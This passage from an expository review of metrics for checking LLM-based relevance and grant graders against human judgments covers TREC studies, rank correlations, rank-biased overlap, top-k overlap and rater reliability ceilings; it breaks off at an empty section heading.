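This explanation fits the other evidence better. Labels from one expert who judged nearly every pair had a tau of 0.85 for precision and 0.92 for NDCG@10 against the combined labels, similar to the graders' values. Recall also works well when there are more relevant documents and a deeper cutoff. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) found a tau of 0.93 for recall at 100 on web queries for which people had labelled an average of 157 passages above 0.

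Unjudged documents cannot by themselves make a grader's ranking of the 15 systems differ from the experts'. The systems can return documents that were not chosen for labelling, and researchers usually count these as irrelevant. This may make all the scores less accurate, but the graders labelled the same 812 pairs as the panel, so both sets of labels have the same gaps.

Missing labels cause much more trouble when only one set of labels has them. Two of the experts left 99 and 87 pairs unjudged. Their individual labels gave taus of 0.16 and 0.30 for recall and 0.54 each for NDCG@10, but 0.67 and 0.86 for precision. This is the opposite of the graders' pattern, so NDCG does not protect against missing labels.

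Fernandes and colleagues conclude that researchers should avoid graders when comparing systems by precision or recall at 10, but one collection with 46 queries is too little evidence for such broad advice. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) tested 20 combinations of model, prompt and worked examples on English web search data from TREC 2020. In all 20, precision at 10 preserved the order of the systems better than NDCG@10 did. They kept some human labels and calculated Spearman's rho for each query separately, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from *NormasTCU*, but they do show that either measure can preserve the order better.

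### A second Portuguese study

*Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (Fernandes and Pereira, October 2026) repeated the NDCG and MRR tests with a different kind of model. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, reads text, chooses an answer from a fixed set and reports probabilities, but it doesn't write text.

Across four collections, kappa between Jev's labels and the existing labels ranged from 0.52 on *NormasTCU* to 0.82 on a collection of court decisions. Another language model had labelled the court decisions before an expert reviewed them, so the 0.82 does not measure agreement with independent human judgment.

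Fernandes and Pereira ranked search systems on the two collections that have labels from human experts:

| Collection | Systems | Kappa | Tau for NDCG@10 | Tau for MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NormasTCU* | 15 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Ulysses-RFCorpus (legislative proposals) | 16 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

As with *NormasTCU*, moderate agreement on labels accompanies close agreement on systems. The rest of the *NormasTCU* pattern is untested here, because Fernandes and Pereira did not rank the systems by precision or recall.

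Jev labeled 35% of the *NormasTCU* documents too high and 10% too low. On the legislative proposals, it labeled 15% too high and 20% too low. Tau is almost the same for both collections, which is further evidence that the direction of a grader's errors matters less than how evenly they are spread across the systems.

### English web search at TREC

Most of the evidence comes from English web search, where TREC provides many competing systems and trained human judges. Each team submits one or more "runs", each containing the lists a system returns for all the queries.

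In an early large test, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to relabel 10,828 passages from a 2021 TREC evaluation with 63 runs and 53 questions. The relabeling cost about $112, they report in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*. Agreement on individual labels was poor, with a kappa of 0.26 after the researchers reduced the labels to relevant or irrelevant. But the original and new labels ranked the runs similarly by NDCG@10, with a tau of 0.86, and the same run came first under both.

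In this test, GPT-3.5 labeled 2,695 passages relevant at TREC's usual cutoff, while people labeled 3,427 relevant. Its labels also separated the runs less well. With human labels, 74% of the pairs of runs differed significantly on NDCG@10, compared with 69% with GPT-3.5's labels.

Upadhyay and colleagues made a larger comparison during TREC 2024, with 77 runs from 19 teams. They took the queries from recent Bing searches shortly before the deadline, so that GPT-4o could not have seen human labels for them in its training data. The model graded passages from 0 to 3 using UMBRELA, an open-source version of a labelling method developed for Bing. NIST's judges labelled 27 queries without the model's help.

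| Measure | Tau between overall rankings of the runs | Average tau on single queries |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG@20 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| NDCG@100 | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Recall at 100 | 0.929 | 0.829 |

On a single query, GPT-4o's labels often put runs in the wrong order. A tau of 0.553 means that about 22% of run pairs swap places, compared with 5.5% when the researchers average the scores over all 27 queries. Averaging helps because errors that favour one run on one query may be offset by errors that favour another run on the next.

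The number of queries therefore matters. Tau for NDCG@20 averaged 0.77 across random sets of nine queries and 0.81 across sets of 18. The researchers consider about ten queries enough for a reasonable correlation, but Voorhees considers differences between rankings noticeable when tau is as low as 0.77. To learn why its system failed on a particular query, a team should read the documents or ask a person to label them.

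GPT-4o was more generous than the NIST judges. They labelled an average of 172 passages per query irrelevant, and GPT-4o gave that label to 108 of the same passages. Some disagreements arose when relevance had to be inferred. For a query about the Roman general Marius, GPT-4o gave the top label to a passage that described him in a series of clues without naming him, while the human judge called it irrelevant. In other cases, GPT-4o's label was more convincing. For a query about cancer rates on "the east coast", a judge gave the top label to a passage about people of Eastern European descent, and the researchers agreed with GPT-4o that it was irrelevant.

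They also tried two ways of combining human and model labels. In one, the judges saw only the passages that GPT-4o had not rejected, which left about 40% fewer to label. In the other, the judges also saw GPT-4o's labels and could change them. Neither method clearly brought the ranking of runs closer to the fully human one. Each method used different queries, so the comparison could easily miss a small benefit.

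### Does a high tau cover the best systems?

Researchers mostly use these collections to test whether a new system is better than the best existing ones. A high tau may not help them, because tau counts every pair of systems equally, including easy comparisons between very good and very bad ones.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the TREC 2024 results to test this. They chose the best runs according to the human labels and recalculated tau for NDCG@20:

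| Runs included | Tau | Pairs that swap places |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 | 5.5% |
| Best 60 | 0.85 | 8% |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 24% |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 21% |

The run that came first under GPT-4o's labels was fifth under the human ones, and the best run under the human labels was sixth under GPT-4o's.

Some of this drop would occur with any second set of labels, because the best runs have such similar scores that small changes can reorder them, and there are only 27 queries. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that chance may explain some of the differences. To judge whether 0.51 is low, we would need to know how well two groups of people agree about the same 20 runs. Upadhyay and colleagues could not afford a second set of human labels, and they describe this as an important missing comparison. The result shows that the overall tau of 0.89 is not evidence that the grader ranks the best runs accurately,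 but it doesn't show that two groups of people would agree more closely.

In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) looked at the same problem in five earlier TREC evaluations, from 2019 to 2023. Tau for NDCG ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, and a version of tau that penalizes swaps near the top more heavily ranged from 0.77 to 0.85. Rank-biased overlap, which they set to focus on the first three or four runs, ranged from 0.54 to 0.97, so the top few runs were nearly the same under both sets of labels in some years and quite different in others.

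Otero and colleagues also checked whether the grader's labels preserved statistically significant differences between systems. Of the pairs of runs that did not differ significantly under the human labels, 54% to 94%, depending on the year, did differ significantly on NDCG under the grader's labels. A researcher using the grader's labels could report an improvement that the human labels do not support.

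Part of the problem is sample size. The grader had labelled several times as many queries as people had, and a test with more queries detects smaller differences. With equal numbers of queries, the range fell to 36% to 67%, and the grader's labels missed 6% to 17% of the differences that were significant under the human labels.

These rates are still high, but they measure more than grader error. The human and grader labels covered different queries, and two sets of queries can favour different systems even if the same people label both. A fair control would split the human-labelled queries into two groups and count how often the groups give different significance results. A nonsignificant result also doesn't prove that two systems are equally good, so some of the "false positives" may be real differences. In Faggioli and colleagues' test, where both sets of labels covered the same questions,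 the model's labels produced fewer significant differences than the human labels.

### How much does a correlation of 0.70 prove?

A rule that involves no judgment can also produce a respectable correlation between system rankings. Gienapp and colleagues studied the common situation in which people have labelled only some of the documents. They kept 256 human labels per query from the TREC 2020 data and compared several ways of filling in the rest, the simplest of which was to label every remaining document irrelevant.

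For precision and recall at 50, the system ranking from this rule's labels had an average Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the ranking from the full human labels. But the rule's labels agreed with the human labels less than expected by chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.34 (as with kappa, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Reporting only the correlation could make the rule's labels look moderately good.

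The rule does much worse on other measures, though, and the language models beat it on all of those in the next table. The models' ranges cover all 20 combinations of model, prompt and worked examples.

| How the missing labels were supplied | NDCG@10 | Precision at 10 | Precision at 50 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All irrelevant | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.70 | −0.34 |
| Language models | 0.64 to 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.32 to 0.58 |

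The 0.70 correlation also depends partly on the retained human labels. If a researcher discarded them and labelled everything irrelevant, every system would score zero, so they could not be ranked. The correlation is therefore a baseline for studies that fill gaps in human labels, not for fully automatic labelling. It is also a Spearman correlation averaged over single queries, so readers should not compare it with a tau of 0.89 calculated from overall scores. Any study that fills gaps this way should report the all-irrelevant result next to the grader's, just as a study using NDCG should report the score of a random ordering.

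### Can grader labels replace human ones?

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded from the TREC 2024 data that GPT-4o's labels "can replace" human labels for comparing runs in evaluations of this kind. Clarke and Dietz disagree, partly because the human and GPT-4o rankings agree only weakly among the best runs. Both helped write the 2023 study, which found a similar overall correlation but warned against giving up human judges.

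Their main objection is that the evaluation is circular. A model that labels documents for relevance can also sort search results by relevance, so the builder of a search system can use the grader as its final step. The system then scores almost perfectly by definition, whether or not people find its results useful.

A team that included researchers from Clarke's university tested this at TREC 2024. It gathered results from 15 preliminary runs and used GPT-4o to label and reorder them, with a prompt different from the official one. The resulting run ranked fifth under the official GPT-4o labels and 28th under the human labels.

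Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did something similar. They reordered the results in every submitted run by the official GPT-4o labels and rescored the runs. Tau between the human and GPT-4o rankings fell to 0.63 for the best 60 runs and to −0.40 for the best five. Twelve runs had an NDCG above 0.95 under GPT-4o's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 under the human labels.

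The reordering improved most of the runs according to the human labels, so builders have a legitimate reason to do it. Fernandes and Pereira used Jev both to label documents and to reorder BM25's results on *NormasTCU*. The reordering raised NDCG@10 from 0.356 to as much as 0.403 under the experts' labels. A researcher could not have measured that gain fairly with Jev's own labels.

Faggioli and colleagues considered two replies to the circularity objection. The grader may be too expensive to run inside a search engine, or it may have extra information, such as a list of facts that a good answer should contain. They found neither fully convincing, because even an expensive model can reorder a short list, and if software can collect the extra facts, a search system can too.

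The main arguments for automatic labels are cost and scale. Faggioli and colleagues paid about one cent per label and cited a similar project that had paid 25 cents for each human label. Cheap labels make it possible to test many more queries and languages, and a model doesn't get tired or bored. But they also argue that relevance ultimately depends on what people find useful. Human judges disagree with one another too, but their disagreements usually don't change how systems rank unless they have a systematic cause. A model's errors may well be systematic, in which case adding more queries would not remove them.

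As a compromise, Gienapp and colleagues train a small classifier for each query on one person's labels and use it only to label that query's remaining documents. With 64 to 256 human labels per query, its correlations for NDCG@50 were 0.96 to 0.97, compared with 0.79 to 0.87 for the language models. For NDCG@10 they were 0.84 to 0.89, so the advantage over the best language models was small. Because each classifier works for only one query, it can't serve as a general ranker, which limits the circularity problem as long as nobody builds it into a search system. The method still requires people to label documents for every new query.

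TREC continued to use both human and automatic labels in 2025. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that human judges labelled passages for 22 long, multi-part queries, and a group of language models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled passages automatically. As in 2024, the overall rankings of 46 runs agreed closely, but scores on single queries varied more. In the NDCG@30 results, the same two runs lead under both kinds of labels, but the run in fourth place under the human labels is eighth under the automatic ones. A team could reasonably use automatic labels to drop its weaker designs and human labels to choose among the best.

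## Course recommendations and grant applications: studies that chose other measures

Granata and colleagues checked their grader against people using two rank correlations and two measures of list overlap. They did use NDCG and precision, but to compare course recommenders. Thelwall and colleagues, who tested graders on grant applications, used only rank correlation and argued that no other measure of accuracy would be useful there.

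### Checking a grader on course lists

Granata and colleagues collected the course lists that three recommenders returned for 20 queries of the kind a student might type, 60 lists in all. The recommenders choose from 34 computer science and engineering courses at two Italian online universities. Twenty participants rated six lists each, for a total of 120 assessments, two per list. They saw each course's title and a model-written summary of its lectures, then scored the course's relevance from 0 to 5.

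GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, then rated the same lists using the same scale. The table shows its agreement with the participants.

| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Jaccard similarity | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of items that two sets share, divided by the number of items in at least one of them. Here, the two sets were the courses that people scored 3 or higher and the courses that the grader scored 3 or higher. If two top-five lists share four items, their Jaccard similarity is 4/6, or 0.67, while their top-five overlap is 0.8. For lists of equal length, the two measures always rank graders in the same order, so reporting one is enough.

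A Jaccard similarity of 1 with no spread means that the grader and the participants always agreed on which courses were relevant. This is surprising for a small model, especially since it did not order the courses perfectly. Many courses probably fell below the relevance cutoff, since the grader later scored about three in ten of the top-five courses below 3 on the full set of 152 queries. Mistakenly including every course in each list would also give a similarity of exactly 1, because the grader and the participants rated the same courses. The figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

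### How rank-biased overlap works

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap (RBO) to compare lists that may have only some items in common, such as the results of two search engines. RBO calculates the overlap between the first items of the two lists, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. It then takes a weighted average:

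RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + A₂p + A₃p² + …)

A₁ is the overlap at depth 1, A₂ the overlap at depth 2, and so on. The researcher chooses p, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the chance that someone reading down both lists continues to the next position. With p = 0.9, the value Granata and colleagues used, this reader compares ten positions on average (Corsi and Urbano, 2024, *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*).

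The next table applies the formula to the three graders of the ten news articles.

| Depth | Weight | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.810 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| RBO (weighted average) | | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| NDCG@5, raw gains | | 0.875 | 0.997 | 0.688 |

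The row for depth 5 is ordinary top-five overlap. The other rows make order matter, because an article near the top of both lists appears in more of the comparisons. An article that the grader and the editors both rank first adds 0.50 to RBO, while one that either ranks fifth adds 0.03.

RBO counts shared items, as top-five overlap does, and gives more credit for agreement near the top, as NDCG does. But its value does not have to fall between theirs. Grader A's RBO is 0.36, well below both its overlap and its NDCG, and only slightly above 0.28, the average for random orderings of the ten articles.

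C scores higher than A on RBO but lower on both other measures. RBO doesn't use the editors' scores, so at depth 1, A's decent first choice (e) and C's nearly worthless one (j) count as equally wrong. C then does better at depths 2 and 3 because it ranks a and b just below j. C's RBO would still be 0.50 if C had put f first instead of j.

RBO needs only two orderings, so researchers can use it when nobody has graded the items. But a low RBO doesn't always mean one list is worse. Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations*, trained the same recommender twice from different random starting points. On records of places people visited in New York, NDCG changed by only 0.1%, but the top-20 lists had a Jaccard similarity of 0.083, or about three shared places. The test counted only one place per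 user as correct, so NDCG could not measure whether the other recommendations were equally good.

### Short lists and ties

RBO is defined for infinite lists, so even identical lists score 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41, when they are compared only to depth 5 with p = 0.9. The scores in the table above are divided by this maximum, as Betello and colleagues recommend for short lists taken from a large catalogue.

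Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, used RBO without this correction. They gave AI search engines the same prompts every day and compared the sources cited on consecutive days. Average Jaccard similarity was between 0.34 and 0.42, depending on the subject, and average RBO was between 0.21 and 0.26. They took the lower RBO as evidence that the order of the sources had changed too, but the gap doesn't prove this, because cutting off the calculation lowers RBO even when the order stays the same.

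Granata and colleagues did normalise RBO, but the grader and the participants ranked the same courses, so the overlap had to reach 1 by the end of each list. If each list had five courses and the researchers divided only by the maximum, a random ordering would still average 0.56 and a complete reversal would score 0.36. A score of 0.96 is far above chance, but it is not directly comparable with a tau of 0.8, because tau averages 0 for random orderings.

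Tau and RBO together suggest where in the lists the disagreements were. In a list of five courses, swapping any two neighbours gives a tau of 0.8, but RBO depends on where the swap occurs. Swapping the first two courses gives an RBO of 0.76, and swapping the last two gives 0.96. The published averages therefore fit the researchers' view that most disagreements were minor, provided that ties did not inflate the averages.

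Ties are likely when people rate several courses from 0 to 5, and Granata and colleagues do not say how they handled ties. If software leaves tied courses in the recommender's original order in both rankings, it creates agreement that is not in the grader's or the participants' ratings. Corsi and Urbano found that breaking ties by document ID inflates RBO in this way. For comparisons with a reference ranking, such as a human consensus, they give a formula that averages over all orders of the tied items.

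The check also doesn't show whether the grader ranks the recommenders correctly. On the 152 queries, NDCG@5 under the grader's labels was 0.755 for the recommender that used only course descriptions, 0.776 for one that used lecture transcripts, and 0.795 for the full system. A grader could order the courses within each list well and still score one recommender's lists too high. The participants rated lists from all three recommenders, so the researchers could also have calculated NDCG from the human scores, although 20 queries may be too few to confirm differences of about 0.02.

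### The case for rank correlation alone

Thelwall and colleagues studied applications to four UK funding calls from 2023, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and the physical sciences. Academic reviewers scored each application from 1 to 6. Funding panel members saw these reviews and then scored the shortlisted applications from 0 to 10.

The applications were confidential, so the researchers ran six models on a secure system with no internet access. The models could read only the sections on the project's vision and approach. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, performed best when the researchers averaged ten scores per application.

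All six models gave higher average scores than the reviewers did in every call. Gemma's averages were 0.3 to 0.8 points higher, and its scores were less than half as spread out. Thelwall and colleagues conclude that precision, recall and average error are irrelevant because the models' scores are known to be too high on average. A funder can still use the models' ranking of the applications, or rescale the scores to match the human ones. Thelwall and colleagues add that funders use final panel scores to rank applications, so "the only useful measure of accuracy is the rank correlation".

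The next table shows the Spearman correlations for Gemma, averaged over the four calls.

| Comparison | Reviewers | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Grader and average human score | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Grader and one person | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| One person and another | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The last two rows are the fairer comparison because averaging several people's scores reduces noise. Agreement is slightly lower between Gemma and an individual reviewer than between two reviewers, and much lower between Gemma and a panel member than between two panel members. Gemma's Kendall's tau with the average reviewer score was between 0.15 and 0.22, which means it would rank two applications in the same order as that score 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

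An earlier study by Sandström and Thelwall (2026), *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, also used rank correlation. It covered 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships in 1994. Gemma 3 27B's scores correlated at 0.33 with the average expert score when it read only titles and summaries. For the 26 applications that two panels had scored, the panels' scores correlated at 0.62.

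*LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports higher figures for proposals to use neutron-scattering instruments at a US laboratory. The model compared every pair of proposals in each round, and its rankings had correlations of about 0.2 to 0.8 with the human ones. However, when two proposals had the same human score, the researchers put them in the model's order. This tends to raise the correlation, so part of the agreement comes from how they broke ties.

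### When the funder pays only for the top few

Thelwall and colleagues are right to reject measures that depend on the level of the scores. In the conference study, direct rating ordered papers about as well as Elo but accepted nearly all of them at a fixed cutoff. But the objection to those measures doesn't apply to top-k overlap or NDCG, because both use only the order of the grader's scores.

Sandström and Thelwall describe the funder's main task as selecting the top-ranked proposals until the money runs out. Rank correlation fits that task poorly. Suppose the ten articles are applications and the funder can pay for two. The human consensus would choose a and b. Here is how four other graders would do.

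| Grader's order | Spearman's rho | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h, j, i | 0.99 | 2 of 2 |
| a, c, b, d, e, f, g, h, i, j | 0.99 | 1 of 2 |
| c, d, a, b, e, f, g, h, i, j | 0.90 | 0 of 2 |
| a, b, j, i, h, g, f, e, d, c | −0.02 | 2 of 2 |

The first two graders each swap one pair of adjacent applicants and have the same correlation. One swap is at the bottom of the ranking and doesn't affect who gets a grant, while the other gives half the grants to the wrong applicant. The third grader has a high correlation but chooses neither of the best two applicants. The last grader chooses both, although its correlation is about zero.

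Such extreme cases are unlikely among hundreds of applications, and a grader with a higher correlation will usually choose better. But you can't tell from the correlation alone how many good choices to expect. CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call* (2026) lists 800 proposals for health research, of which 32 received funding. Suppose a grader has Gemma's correlation of 0.26 with the human consensus, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with an equally strong relationship at every level. About four of the grader's top 32 would then be among the consensus's top 32, compared with one or two for a random choice.

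The estimate depends on the relationship being equally strong at the top, which a correlation over the whole list cannot show. A grader might recognise hopeless applications but be unable to separate good ones from excellent ones. The UK results are weak evidence of this, since Gemma's correlation was lower for the shortlisted applications that the panels scored, but that comparison also involves different raters and a different scale. Thelwall and colleagues could test the idea directly by reporting how many of the reviewers' top applications each model ranked near the top.

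The best argument for using the whole list is that the funding line may be unknown, but a researcher can still report top-k overlap at several plausible lines. The UK panels rank applications without knowing how many will be funded, and the laboratory in Ding and colleagues' study accepted between 20% and 65% of proposals for one instrument, depending on the round.

NDCG and RBO don't suit this grant decision either, because they give more weight to higher ranks, and a funder that pays for all 32 projects doesn't care about their order. Top-k overlap and the average human score of the chosen applications fit the decision better.

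Early screening calls for measuring recall, the share of suitable proposals that get through, because the main risk is rejecting a good proposal. La Caixa, the Spanish foundation behind the health research call, uses language models to flag weak proposals, and it rejects a flagged proposal without full review only if two human reviewers also judge it weak. Under the same assumptions as before, the lowest-ranked fifth of the 800 proposals would still include about two of the best 32. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026), which covers 959 proposals, therefore concentrates on recall.

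| Decision | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Fund a fixed number of applications | Top-k overlap and the average human score of those chosen |
| Reject weak applications before full review | Recall of the applications worth funding |
| Accept everything above a fixed score | Precision and recall at that score, and the average difference from human scores |
| Show a list to readers who may stop early | NDCG with graded human scores, or RBO with only a human ranking |
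| Choose between any two applications, as in breaking a tie | Kendall's tau over the whole list |
| Check whether two versions of a grader pick the same items | Jaccard similarity, or RBO if order matters |

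## How errors in the human average limit both measures

The human consensus is an average of a few people's ratings, and different people would have produced a different average. In the UK grant study, the scores that two reviewers gave the same application correlated at only 0.24. So some of a grader's apparent mistakes are mistakes in the human scores.

### Reliability and the ceiling on correlation

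The standard model splits each rating into two parts:

rating = true value + rater error

An item's true value is the average rating it would get from an unlimited number of similar raters. Individual ratings differ from the true value by errors that vary from rater to rater and average zero. When J people rate an item, their errors partly cancel, so the variance (squared standard deviation) of the error in their mean rating is one rater's error variance divided by J.

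Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

reliability of one rater = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of one rater's error)

For a panel's mean, the last term is divided by J. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result from the reliability of one rater, R₁:

reliability of the panel mean = J × R₁ / (1 + (J − 1) × R₁)

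Psychologists use this formula to predict how lengthening a test will change its reliability. Here, extra raters take the place of extra questions.

Reliability limits how closely any grader can match the panel. If the grader's scores are unrelated to the raters' errors, those errors spread out the human averages without bringing them any closer to the grader's scores. It follows that

correlation with the panel mean = correlation with the true values × √(reliability of the panel mean)

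A correlation with the true values cannot exceed 1, so the ceiling is the square root of the panel's reliability.

Huang and Zhou estimated these figures from the 8,655 ICLR 2025 papers that were not withdrawn. The reliability of one reviewer was 0.327, and papers had 4.05 reviewers on average, so the reliability of the mean is 4.05 × 0.327 / (1 + 3.05 × 0.327), or 0.663. They put the ceiling at 0.815, which is the correlation with the human average expected even of a grader that gave every paper its true value.

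Reviewers outside ICLR also tend to agree weakly. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) cites an analysis of 48 studies of journal reviewing that found an average reliability of 0.34. Sandström and Thelwall cite correlations between grant reviewers that often fall between 0.2 and 0.4.

The next table shows what more ICLR reviewers would achieve.

| Reviewers per paper | Reliability of their mean | Ceiling on correlation |
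|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 4.05 (actual average) | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Dividing a grader's correlation with the reviewers' means by the ceiling estimates its correlation with the true values. Across all submissions, GPT-4o-mini's direct ratings had a correlation of 0.204 with the reviewers' means, and dividing by the ceiling of 0.815 gives an estimate of 0.25. Reviewer error therefore explains only a small part of the poor result.

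Charles Spearman's full version of this correction also divides by the square root of the grader's own reliability. That isn't appropriate for judging a grader as people will use it, because the result of a single run reflects random variation as well as the grader's judgment. This variation can be large. Huang and Zhou found a reliability of 0.417 for a single direct rating.

Corrected correlations can also be unstable. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* describes a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to an impossible 1.72. Researchers should report the uncorrected correlation and the ceiling alongside any corrected correlation.

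### Why the smaller ICLR sample has a higher ceiling

Huang and Zhou give a ceiling of 0.951 for their sample of 232 papers. The reviewers came from the same conference and were presumably no more accurate, but the papers in the sample differed more in quality.

The standard deviation of the mean scores was 1.16 for the full set and 2.16 for the sample, which is enough to reproduce the higher ceiling:

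- In the full set, the variance is 1.16², or 1.35. With a reliability of 0.663, error accounts for the other 33.7%, or 0.45.
- In the sample, the variance is 2.16², or 4.67. If error still accounts for 0.45, the reliability is 1 − 0.45 / 4.67, or 0.90, and the ceiling is 0.95.

This ceiling is slightly too high, because the researchers selected papers by their reviewers' scores. A paper with a mean of 9 probably had some generous reviewers, so selecting extreme scores also selects large errors. If scores in the full set follow a bell curve, correcting for this lowers the ceiling to about 0.93.

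Other studies also show that reliability depends on how much the rated items differ in quality. In *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior*, nine experts rated 60 answers from three sources. A single expert's reliability was 0.93 across all the answers but lower within each source, where the answers were more alike. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) warns that grant proposals of similar quality can produce a reliability estimate of zero, even when ratings are reliable enough across all proposals. A funder that measures reliability only on its shortlist may therefore wrongly conclude that its reviewers rate proposals at random.

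A reliability figure therefore applies only to one kind of rater and one set of items. Dividing a grader's correlation by the ceiling doesn't make results from different sets comparable, either. GPT-4o-mini's direct ratings reach 44% of the ceiling on the 232 papers and 25% on the full set. But a grader whose errors are equally large on both sets will also correlate better where the papers differ more, so the wider spread among the 232 papers could explain most of that gap.

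### What rater error does to the top five

To see how the same errors affect NDCG and overlap, suppose the scores given earlier for the ten news articles are their true values. Suppose also that five editors rate each article, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The error in each article's mean then has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the error in the difference between two means has a standard deviation of about 0.63.

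Articles e and f rank fifth and sixth, with scores of 2.8 and 2.7. Because the scores are so close, the two articles change places in about 44% of panels, and adding more editors lowers that rate slowly.

| Number of editors | Chance that e and f change places | Chance that a and b change places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 44% |
| 5 | 44% | 38% |
| 20 | 38% | 26% |
| 100 | 24% | 8% |

Even the average of 500 editors' scores would put e and f in the wrong order about 6% of the time. The five-editor panel has a reliability of 0.91, which most researchers would consider excellent. That reliability is high because the best and worst articles are far apart, but this gap doesn't help determine which article ranks fifth.

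Suppose a grader ranks the articles in their true order, so its top five is a, b, c, d, e. The next table shows the grader's scores against two possible panels. The first misjudges e and f, the second misjudges a and b, and both give every other article its true value.

| Panel's scores | Top-five overlap | NDCG@5, raw gains | NDCG@5, exponential gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| e gets 2.5 and f gets 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
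| a gets 4.2 and b gets 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The first panel's errors reduce the grader's overlap score by a fifth but its raw-gain NDCG by only about 2%. The second panel's errors lower NDCG, especially with exponential gains, but don't affect overlap.

Across all possible panels of five, this perfect grader would have an average overlap of about 0.87. It would match the whole top five for only about 37% of panels, because f can overtake c or d as well as e. Grader B, which has f instead of e, would match the top five for a little over a quarter of panels. An evaluation with one panel could easily rank B above the perfect grader.

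The perfect grader's NDCG@5 would average about 0.98. With raw-score gains, the editors' errors cancel out on average in the grader's own DCG, which still averages 11.21. But sorting by the panel's scores moves articles up when the errors in their scores are positive, so the ideal DCG averages about 11.44 instead of 11.21.

This inflation lowers every grader's NDCG by roughly 2%, since they share an ideal DCG. Random errors make all the graders look slightly worse on average over many panels without favouring any of them, but a single panel can favour one by chance.

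### Ceilings for overlap and precision

Overlap also has a ceiling. In *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, Bartoš and Martinková (2022) found that if true values and errors are normally distributed, the expected overlap between a panel's top k items and the true top k depends only on the panel's reliability and the share of items selected.

They applied this to grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health, where the reliability of one reviewer was 0.34, each application had 2.79 reviewers on average, and 18% were selected. About 40% of the selected applications would not belong in the true top 18%. A perfect grader's top 18% would therefore be expected to include only about 60% of the applications the reviewers selected.

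Errors in the human average lower the highest achievable top-k precision more when fewer items are selected. In the grant programmes that Bartoš and Martinková examined, the estimated share of wrong choices ranged from 18%, where about half of the applications were selected, to 75%, where 5% were. For ICLR 2025, the same formula gives an expected overlap of 0.58 between a perfect grader's top tenth and the reviewers' top tenth.

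Most of the wrongly chosen items are close to the cutoff, so they are usually nearly as good as the ones they replace. A low ceiling on overlap therefore doesn't mean that the panel made serious mistakes.

For thresholded precision, Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues (2018), in *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments*, give a direct formula. Let s be the chance that the raters pass an item that should pass, and t the chance that they reject one that should fail. Then

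observed precision = true precision × (s + t − 1) + (1 − t)

Suppose s is 0.9 and t is 0.8. A grader with a true precision of 0.8 appears to have 0.76, and one with 0.6 appears to have 0.62. The errors shrink the gap between them from 0.20 to 0.14, and even a perfect grader scores only 0.9.

Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate true precision if an expert rechecks a sample of the labels to measure s and t. But these estimates are uncertain, and when Goldberg and colleagues allowed for that in comparisons of search engines, some differences no longer looked statistically significant. The correction also assumes that the raters are equally accurate on every system's results, so it can't fix labels that favour one system.

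Random errors matter less when the goal is to rank search systems over many queries. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, had new assessors relabel a web-search collection. The overlap between the old and new relevance labels was only 0.15, but the system rankings they produced by NDCG had a correlation of 0.897.

### Differences of opinion and shared bias

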